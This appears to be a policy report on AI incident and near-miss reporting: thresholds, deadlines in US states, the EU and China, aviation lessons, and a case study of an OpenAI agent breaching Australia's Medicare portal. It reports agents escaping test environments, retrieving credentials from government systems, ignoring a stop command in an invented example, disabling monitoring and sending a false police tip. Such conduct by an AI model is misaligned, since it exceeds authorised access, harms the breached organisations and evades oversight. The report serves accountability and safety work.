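Developers have an incentive to stay silent, because a report mainly helps other developers, who can look for the same weakness, while the drawbacks fall on the company that files it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. For example, after OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face, the Office opened an investigation. If a developer with the same weakness had kept quiet, the Office would have had nothing to investigate. Developers can make the decision less self-serving by setting a rule in advance, such as reporting whenever an agent gets past all but one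 of its safeguards.

If legislators set a high threshold for reporting, overseers learn about few events, and mostly after the harm has happened. But overseers may have to read thousands of reports about events that came to nothing if the threshold is low.

### The federal definition and channel

NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a control near miss if it "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Suppose an engineer leaves a password to the payroll system in a folder that a test agent can read. If the agent logs in with it without being told to, that is a control incident. If another engineer removes the password before the agent uses it, that is a near miss.

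The definition leaves out close calls that a person causes, such as a spy's failed attempt to copy model weights. Some of these may already count as full cybersecurity incidents, because the older federal definition of that term includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system.

Reporting near misses to the three agencies is voluntary, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no near misses have occurred.

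Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers only actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

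Whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many can greatly change the totals. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs. An overseer could count each run as a near miss, or count the faulty setup behind them once.

### The case for mandatory reporting

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses.

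Near misses are worth collecting partly because they are far more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. Another healthcare estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio were similar for AI, an overseer that saw one serious accident a year could learn from several near misses a week.

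Near misses also show which safeguards failed and which one worked. If reports from five companies describe agents escaping a sandbox through the same kind of software, an overseer can warn the rest of the industry before an agent does damage. According to Hoefer, a large collection of reports could also reveal behaviour that looks alarming in tests but rarely leads to harm.

This argument has a limit, because frequent small failures may have different causes from rare large ones. Thousands of blocked requests to forbidden websites would reveal little about a model that can deceive its monitors, and nobody would notice a successful deception to report it.

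Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, argue for a lower threshold on different grounds. If companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, governments will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. The state laws also require little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena think the laws could cover many more events without much burden. The two would keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Their argument is convincing about the effort of filling in the form, but developers must also find and classify the events, and government staff must read the reports.

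A less burdensome change would be to remove the injury requirement from the categories states already use. Arnold and Llerena would make the theft of a model or loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. A version of the federal FRONTIER Act does much the same, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. These events should be rare, so including them would add few reports.

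### The case for voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels because it expects overly broad reporting duties to produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. If the definitions were also vague, each company would interpret them differently, and officials could not compare their reports.

Its other worry, that legal duties will discourage sharing, extends to penalties, lawsuits and competitive harm.

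The Forum has its own voluntary channel, through which members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for specified safety and security purposes. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements, though its brief gives no examples.

This channel is a poor substitute for reports to an overseer. The Forum began with a pilot among six member companies, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments. The channel's three subjects clearly include a newly discovered way to jailbreak a model, but they may not cover other near misses, such as a password left in the wrong folder.

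### What aviation shows

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that better information sharing between airlines might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

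The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975 and had NASA run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. They have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines.

NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them to punish anyone. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a separate FAA policy, a pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still find a violation using other evidence. The pilot must also meet other conditions, such as having a clean recent record.

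ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year since it began. According to the nine-industry study *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, NASA regularly gives feedback on hazards, and the reports have revealed information unavailable elsewhere. But NASA cannot order an airline or airport to fix a problem, so the system's effect on safety is hard to separate from that of the people who act on its warnings.

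The number of reports also cannot show how often something goes wrong. Suppose reports of pilots entering the wrong runway rise from 100 to 150 in a year. There may have been 250 such mistakes each year, with pilots reporting 40% in the first and 60% in the second. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need to know the share of mistakes that pilots report and the number of flights. The same problem would affect voluntary AI reports. A developer that reports 20 near misses may be less safe than one that reports two, or it may be better at noticing them.

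Aviation supports part of the Forum's case, since a voluntary reporting system with legal protection has collected much useful information. But airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, so the voluntary system supplements mandatory reporting.

ASRS also depends on individuals, who can protect their own licences by reporting. An AI company deciding whether to disclose its failures has different incentives. The aviation example therefore supports a confidential channel for engineers at AI companies more than it supports one that only their employers can use. Such a channel could reveal many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

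The US railway regulator modelled a programme on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to recruit, but each one that refused would leave a larger gap in coverage. Competition between them may also discourage sharing. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has very few unions.

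### When near-miss reporting works

The nine-industry study also covered nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes reporting systems along seven dimensions, and the table shows where ASRS falls on each.

| Dimension | Options | Aviation's ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
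| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Aviation workers report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with identifying details removed |
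| Action after a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing |

In this scheme, a hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, such as a faulty firewall. It becomes a situation once it comes into contact with the outside world, and a near miss when an event occurs that could have caused harm but did not.

The policy goal affects most of the other choices. People report their mistakes more readily if the recipient can't punish them, but a regulator needs that power to hold companies accountable. The nine-industry study found that few systems pursue both goals and suggests that governments may need a separate system for each. Mandatory reporting to a regulator, as GovAI proposes, could therefore discourage the candour that makes near-miss reports useful. To address this, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which limit how others can use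 a report against the company that filed it.

Near-miss reporting systems need clear definitions and enough detail about what happened. Reporting is usually voluntary, though it can be mandatory, and researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

Clear definitions matter for mandatory systems too. When US rules were vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their cars had defects or that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. This supports the Forum's demand for precision, but a precise rule can still leave out important events. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about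 breaches fell by 13.1%. The AI laws' requirement that a theft of weights cause injury could leave a similar gap.

### An invented example

Suppose an overseer supervises ten developers, which together notice 4,000 unwanted events a year. All figures in this example are invented.

| Tier | Events a year | Worth acting on | What a tiered system would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm outside the company | 4 | 4 | A full individual report |
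| 2. An agent leaves its test environment without causing harm, or only the last safeguard stops it | 60 | 30 | A short individual report |
| 3. An earlier safeguard stops the agent, or staff find a weakness that no agent has used | 3,936 | 40 | An entry in a quarterly summary |

The overseer's staff need two hours to read each individual report and another 40 hours to act on an event that warrants action. They need eight hours to read a quarterly summary, and can identify half of the tier 3 events worth acting on from the summaries. A narrow threshold requires individual reports only on tier 1 events, while a broad one requires them on all events.

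| Threshold | Reports a year | Share of individual reports worth acting on | Staff hours | Useful events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 100% | 168 | 4 of 74 |
| Broad | 4,000 | About 2% | 10,960 | 74 of 74 |
| Tiers | 64 individual reports and 40 summaries | 53% | 2,608 | 54 of 74 |

If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, handling reports under the broad threshold would take almost seven people. An overseer with two employees would have 3,200 hours. If they took the reports in random order, they could deal with only about 29% of them, and on average would act on 22 useful events but leave three of the four harmful ones unread. The Forum fears this problem, although even a crude label for harmful events would help.

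With tiers, the same two people could read everything and would find nearly three-quarters of the useful events. Even if the summaries proved useless, they would find 34 useful events, compared with four under the narrow threshold.

The results depend on developers putting events in the right tier. If developers wrongly moved 20 of the 60 tier 2 events into tier 3, a third of the most serious warnings would be reported only in the summaries. The two employees would have time left to check about 300 of the original records behind the summaries and could expect to find one or two of the misplaced events, which should be enough to prompt a closer look.

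### Designs between the extremes

Severity scores let an overseer concentrate on the worst events. The federal guidance leaves each organisation to set its own scale, but a common one would make companies easier to compare. The scale should consider how many safeguards failed and which systems the agent could reach, as well as the damage done. An agent that reaches a hospital's network may cause no harm only because it happens to stop there. Failed safeguards and reachable systems are better guides to what might happen next time, and an outsider can check both against the logs.

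Grouped periodic reports would suit minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them, although anonymity makes it harder for an overseer to ask follow-up questions. California already receives quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and could collect near misses on the same schedule. But a developer might then find a flaw in widely used testing software in January and not mention it until April, so a periodic system needs an exception for weaknesses that other companies may share.

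Regulators could also adapt the hybrid framework in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). For frontier developers, a sensible version would require individual reports on the top two tiers and summaries of the third, with a separate confidential channel for employees. This would require more resources from the overseer than a narrow threshold, but it would not depend on companies volunteering their most embarrassing failures.

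Arnold and Llerena note that some events will matter less once people understand them, so regulators could adjust any starting threshold as they learn. New York's new office can already add reporting requirements by rule. Frequent changes would make it hard to compare one year with the next, so a regulator should keep a few basic categories fixed, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission.

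## The first notice to a regulator: deadlines, contents and channels

Once a developer has decided that it must report an event, it has between one hour and 15 days to send the first notice, depending on the law and often on the kind of harm. New York's and Illinois's deadlines apply from 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
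| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | When the developer discovers the risk |
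| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
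| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several member states | 2 days | When the provider learns of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same |
| China | Incident affecting critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | When the network operator learns of the incident |
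| China | Incident at a central government body or an affiliated institution | 2 hours | Same |
| China | Incident at any other network operator | 4 hours | Same |

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows 15 days for the first notice, five times as long as New York's 72 hours. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law.

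The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which usually means that somebody has been hurt. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model against a hospital, the rule would probably not apply until the attack injured someone, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

For systemic-risk models, the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The periods in the table come from Commitment 9 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). They bind only signatories and do not apply in exceptional circumstances. A non-signatory would still find it hard to justify taking longer. The Code allows less time for a cyberattack than for a death, presumably because officials can still limit an attack that is spreading.

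Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after it learns of the harm. If a developer reads about a death on 1 March and finds on 20 March that its model probably contributed, its report is due by 30 March. An overseer should ask what the developer did between 1 and 20 March, since a company that is slow to search its logs also delays its own deadline.

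The reporting periods in Article 73, as adopted in 2024, are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so.

China's deadlines are the shortest by far, but they apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's unofficial translation, an operator must classify an incident when it learns of it and report it if it falls into one of the more serious grades. An operator with a four-hour deadline must both classify and report the incident within that time. Its contracts must also require security and maintenance suppliers to tell it about incidents, since a supplier may notice one first.

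### What the notice must contain

The three states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A complete notice could read: "On 3 March 2027 an AI agent ignored a stop command and moved a laboratory robot, breaking a technician's finger. This qualifies because loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury. The incident involved internal use."

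An official reading a notice this short would not know which model was involved, whether the company had shut the agent down, or whether other agents had the same fault. Such a notice takes minutes to write, which makes a 15-day deadline harder to justify. To make the notice more useful, a developer should add the model's name, the current state of the danger, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions.

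The European Commission published a template for serious incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. That commitment lists nine items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations
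2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows how the model was involved
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
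9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

Only the first seven are due in the initial report. Developers answer to the best of their knowledge, record what they do not yet know, and give more detail for more severe incidents. One report can cover several similar incidents within the reporting period, such as an agent repeating the same mistake on 20 websites, but the deadline for the earliest incident still applies.

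Officials may be able to use the seventh item soonest, though it is easy to leave blank. After a theft of weights, for example, a developer could recommend that officials ask cloud companies to look for the stolen model on their servers.

China's list is closer to the EU's than to California's. It covers the organisation and systems affected, the time, place, nature and impact of the incident, the steps taken and how well they worked, and the harm that may follow. It also includes a preliminary analysis of the cause, leads such as possible attackers and the weaknesses they exploited, planned action, requests for help, and protection of the scene. For ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the operator must also give the amount, method and date of payment.

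An operator that cannot yet judge the cause, impact or likely course of the incident may first send only the basic facts about the organisation, the systems and the event. The rest is due within 24 hours according to the China Law Library translation, but "promptly" according to DLA Piper (2025). Planning for 24 hours is safer until a Chinese lawyer has checked the original text.

### Where to send it

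California's Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the state's portal, which developers reach through a link or QR code on the Cal OES website. The portal accepts both incident reports and the periodic summaries of internal-use risk, so staff should check that they have chosen the right type of submission.

The New York and Illinois laws require similar systems, which must also be open to the public. Before January, a developer should ask New York's office and both Illinois offices how they want to receive an urgent report, and whether anyone reads reports on weekends.

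In China, operators can use the 12387 hotline to report incidents. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* also lists a website, a WeChat mini program and official account, an email address and a fax number. Operators must report possible crimes to the police immediately.

In the United States, developers can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. An ordinary break-in or theft goes to CISA's general reporting service. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* make such reports mandatory for civilian federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else.

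A stricter federal rule is planned, with deadlines of 72 hours for reporting substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours for ransomware payments, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule will bind operators of critical infrastructure, so an AI developer will have to check whether the final text covers it. The rule was not finalised in September and was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA has meanwhile added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to its incident reports, which suits break-ins better than incidents such as an agent making an unauthorised payment.

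### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, a developer in San Francisco discovers that someone has copied the weights of a model it sells in the United States and the EU. Nobody has been hurt. The developer has signed the EU Code.

| Recipient | Is a notice due? |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Yes, by 09:00 on Saturday 16 January, San Francisco time |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, because a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
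| Police, under the states' 24-hour rule | No, because there is no critical safety incident yet |
| CISA and other federal agencies | No, but a voluntary report is sensible |
| Investors | Only if the company is listed and decides that the theft is material; if it decides on Monday, by Friday 15 January |
| Chinese authorities | Only if the theft affects a network in China and is severe enough; for most companies, by 13:00 on Monday |

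The developer does not need to prove that the thieves took a complete copy before it reports to the AI Office, because the Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer. The deadline falls at 18:00 Brussels time on a Saturday. Friday morning in San Francisco is already late afternoon in Brussels, so the developer should aim to report on Thursday.

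Counting Monday as day one, day six is Saturday 16 January. At 15:00 that day, a hospital tells the developer that a patient died after attackers disabled the hospital's computers. The hospital's logs contain strong evidence that the attackers used the stolen model. The theft now appears to have resulted in a death, so the state laws apply.

| Recipient | New deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority | Sunday 17 January, 15:00 | 24 hours, if the attackers could soon endanger someone else |
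| AI Office | Monday 18 January, 15:00 | 2 days, if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible |
| New York's office | Tuesday 19 January, 15:00 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Illinois's agency and Attorney General | Tuesday 19 January, 15:00 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| AI Office | Tuesday 26 January | 10 days for a death |
| Cal OES | Sunday 31 January | 15 days from discovery |

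The 72 hours include a Sunday and a federal holiday, and neither state's reporting clause excludes those days. California could learn of the death 12 days after New York does, even though the developer is based in California.

It makes more sense to count the Code's ten days from Saturday than from the discovery of the theft, because otherwise the deadline for reporting a death could pass before the death occurred. Someone could still argue for the earlier start, which would bring the deadline forward to 21 January. The developer can avoid that dispute by updating the AI Office at once, which it has reason to do anyway because the report it sent on Thursday is now badly out of date. Once it has written the urgent notices, it also has no good reason to delay notifying California until the end of the month.

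### A fast notice or a complete one

The main argument for speed is that early notice may let officials limit the damage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, so that the agency can coordinate any emergency response. In the example above, a warning on Monday might have given hospitals five days to prepare, while even an excellent account of the theft three weeks later would have come too late to help them.

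The same proposal defines an incident very broadly, as any event that weakens a claim in the safety case a developer has made to the government. This could include a single test result that turns out to be wrong. A 24-hour deadline is hard to justify when nobody outside the company can act on the news, for example when an agent has disabled its monitoring in a laboratory and staff have already shut the agent down. In that case, it is better to wait a few days for an accurate explanation.

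Industry groups have long argued for more time. Miller (2021), in testimony to a US House committee on cybersecurity reporting, asked for deadlines of at least 72 hours and for reports only on verified intrusions. These requests are reasonable because early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, the engineers who could correct them are busy containing it, and officials who act on a mistake may do harm. If a first notice wrongly identified a contractor's account as the one the thief used, investigators could lose days.

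But if developers had to report only verified incidents, those that investigated most slowly would get the most time to report. False alarms are also less of a concern under the state AI laws, because their thresholds are so high that few events will reach them.

A brief first notice followed by amendments resolves most of this disagreement, and nearly all the regimes in the table allow it. Article 73 lets a provider begin with an incomplete report, and China accepts the basic facts first. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident. California, New York and Illinois permit an amended report but don't require one. A developer there could file a vague first report and never update it, so officials in those states should ask for a date by which the developer will send more information.

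A staged notice works only if readers can tell facts from guesses. The developer in the example could set out its first notice to the AI Office like this:

| Status | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Someone copied model weights to an outside address between 02:10 and 04:55 UTC on 10 January |
| Suspected | The thief used a contractor's account, because the account was active at that time from an unfamiliar location |
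| Unknown | Who has the weights, whether the copy is complete and whether anyone has run it |
| Next update | 18 January, or sooner if the developer finds the copy or learns of any harm |

### How first notices fail

Developers can miss a deadline by starting the clock late. Suppose an engineer in New York reads logs on Monday at 09:00 that clearly show a critical safety incident, but the company's lawyers do not see them until Thursday at 09:00. The lawyers may think they have until Sunday. An overseer could reasonably say that the company learned the facts on Monday, so its time has just run out. OpenAI's failure to escalate its models' unauthorised communication shows how easily days can pass this way. Engineers should be able to start the clock without a lawyer's agreement.

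A notice can also be sent on time but to the wrong place, as when OpenAI wrote to a general public inbox in Australia. Under the state laws, a report to Cal OES satisfies the 24-hour rule only if Cal OES is the appropriate authority for that danger, and a call to the police does not replace the later report to Cal OES. Developers should keep a list of recipients for each regime, with a contact for nights and weekends, and test it during incident drills.

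Some guesses in a first notice are hard to spot because they read like findings. A developer that writes "No customer data was affected" on the first day usually means only that it has found no sign of any so far, and the difference matters to a regulator deciding whether to warn anyone. It would be more honest to say which logs staff have searched and which remain.

Under China's rules, an operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete, false or misleading report causes significant harm. Operators that took proper steps to prevent, report and deal with an incident may receive a lighter penalty or none.

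A developer that reports to several regulators can also contradict itself, though some differences between notices are legitimate. In the example, the developer would tell the AI Office that the incident began on 10 January, when the thief copied the weights. It might give New York the date of the patient's death, because the theft was not a critical safety incident until then. An official who compared the two notices could suspect that the company was hiding something, and comparisons are likely because all three states let their offices pass reports to other government bodies. The developer should therefore give both dates in each notice and explain the difference.

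Other contradictions are mistakes, such as when the legal team in Brussels works from Thursday's facts and the team in New York from Saturday's. The simplest remedy is for staff to write every notice from a single record of the incident, with all times in UTC. One person should approve the notices and keep a list of who received which version. If the developer later finds that the thief used a different account from the one it reported, it can then send the correction to everyone who received the original claim.

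## Telling affected parties, other developers and the public

Regulators can often wait a few days for a report, but an organisation that an AI agent has broken into may need to change its passwords within the hour. A developer should therefore contact the victim first, whatever deadlines it has with regulators.

| Audience | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | What the agent reached, how it got in, and what to close or change | Within hours, while the investigation continues |
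| Other developers | The safeguard that failed, how to check for the same gap, and the fix | Within days, once the developer understands the gap |
| The public | What happened, whom it affected, when the company found out and what it still doesn't know | A short notice early, and a full account after the investigation |

The voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA follows a similar order. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It has no separate practice for warning other developers.

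### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and searched technical files and source code there.

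Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Several of the other dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the Medicare service |
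| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of old training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
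| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken far too long to inform the government (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). He also raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). Richard Marles, who met Altman earlier in September as acting prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned the breach. The government set up a taskforce and began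 investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use channels that reach several parts of a government (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

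OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI's decision to finish investigating before disclosing caused a much longer delay than the public inbox, which drew much of the criticism. OpenAI held the news for at least 29 days, and the email then sat unread for about a day and a half. The government was slow too. After staff read the email, the news took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office, and Services Australia took 11 days to ask OpenAI for details.

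Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip its model had sent them, which the company had found at least a week earlier.

### What a victim needs to know

OpenAI described the breach to Services Australia as a "security vulnerability" and reported it through a channel suited to vulnerabilities. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI generally reports flaws in other organisations' software through the recipient's own procedure, often a security email address. That works well when a researcher has found a flaw without exploiting it. But OpenAI's own model had already exploited this one, so Services Australia had to investigate an intrusion as well as fix the flaw. A phone call to its security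 team and to the national cybersecurity agency would have made that clearer.

The email did include some useful facts. OpenAI explained that the model could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its public statement 18 days later, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials. The company may have learned this in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email could have left those credentials in use. Until a developer has checked all the logs, it should advise the victim to replace every password and key its model could have reached.

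A notice to a victim should give:

- the times of the agent's activity and the network addresses it used, so that the victim can search its own logs
- the way in, and whether it is still open
- what the agent read, copied, changed or left behind
- where the developer now holds any copied data, and who can see it
- an engineer's phone number and the time of the next update

A transcript of the agent's run may contain copies of the victim's files, and the developer may need to keep it as evidence. The developer and the victim should agree on who can read the transcript and when the developer will delete it. The developer should also exclude the files from any later training.

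Victims may have their own legal deadlines. Under EU data protection law, for example, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify its regulator. A hospital can't describe a breach properly to its regulator if the only detailed record is in a developer's logs.

OpenAI contacted the Victorian health department on 10 September and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September. It did not tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, the day after Albanese's announcement. OpenAI said the institute's case fell below its disclosure threshold because the agents' access "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A failed break-in is still worth reporting to the target, because the report shows which defences an agent has tested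 and takes little effort to write.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the federal guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies recommend coordinating with victims and creating a channel for their reports, but the guidance is voluntary, so victims cannot enforce it. The state laws on critical safety incidents do not fill this gap, because they direct reports to officials. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. But a law that required reports only to the government could still leave a private company waiting to hear that an agent had broken into its network, so it should include a separate duty to tell the victim.

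### Warning other developers

Other developers can use a warning to look for the same failure in their own systems. Anthropic found its own break-ins this way after OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face. A private warning can also include technical details that would be dangerous to publish.

A useful warning can be short. One might read, "Our test machines had no direct internet connection, but an agent got out through the server that supplies software packages. Check whether yours can forward requests to outside addresses. We have switched to a fixed set of stored packages." Another developer could check for this gap the same day without knowing which company the agent had attacked. OpenAI's response to its own incidents included a similar fix, which blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave models stored copies of web pages instead.

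The main private channel is the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The pilot covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum limited it to three narrow categories of information so that the people working on those risks would receive warnings they could use.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Would it cover an agent's escape from a test? |
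|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Yes, if the agent got round safeguards in the model; less clearly if the hole was in the test environment |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Only if someone was trying to gain access to the model or manipulate it |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy | Yes, if the escape revealed such an ability |

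The Forum should state explicitly that the first category includes test environments, given how many of the incidents of 2026 began in one.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes:

- detecting threats
- developing safer models
- planning incident response
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and abnormal behaviour
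- finding weaknesses in their own systems

All nine are limited to safety and security, so a member that learned how a rival's agent solved a difficult hacking task could use the information to improve its defences but not to build a better product. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

There is little public evidence of how well the sharing works. The Forum reports improvements at member firms and says the first year produced practical resources for dealing with misuse, but it gives no figures for how many warnings members sent or how quickly others acted on them. It could publish both figures without revealing the contents of any warning.

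### Telling the public

Fischer and Presta report that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months about Gemini's break-ins at three companies during an outside test, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Some delay might have been reasonable if the companies needed time to repair their systems, but that would not explain why Google announced the break-ins only after a newspaper asked. OpenAI likewise said nothing publicly about the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it, six weeks after OpenAI's security team documented the incident.

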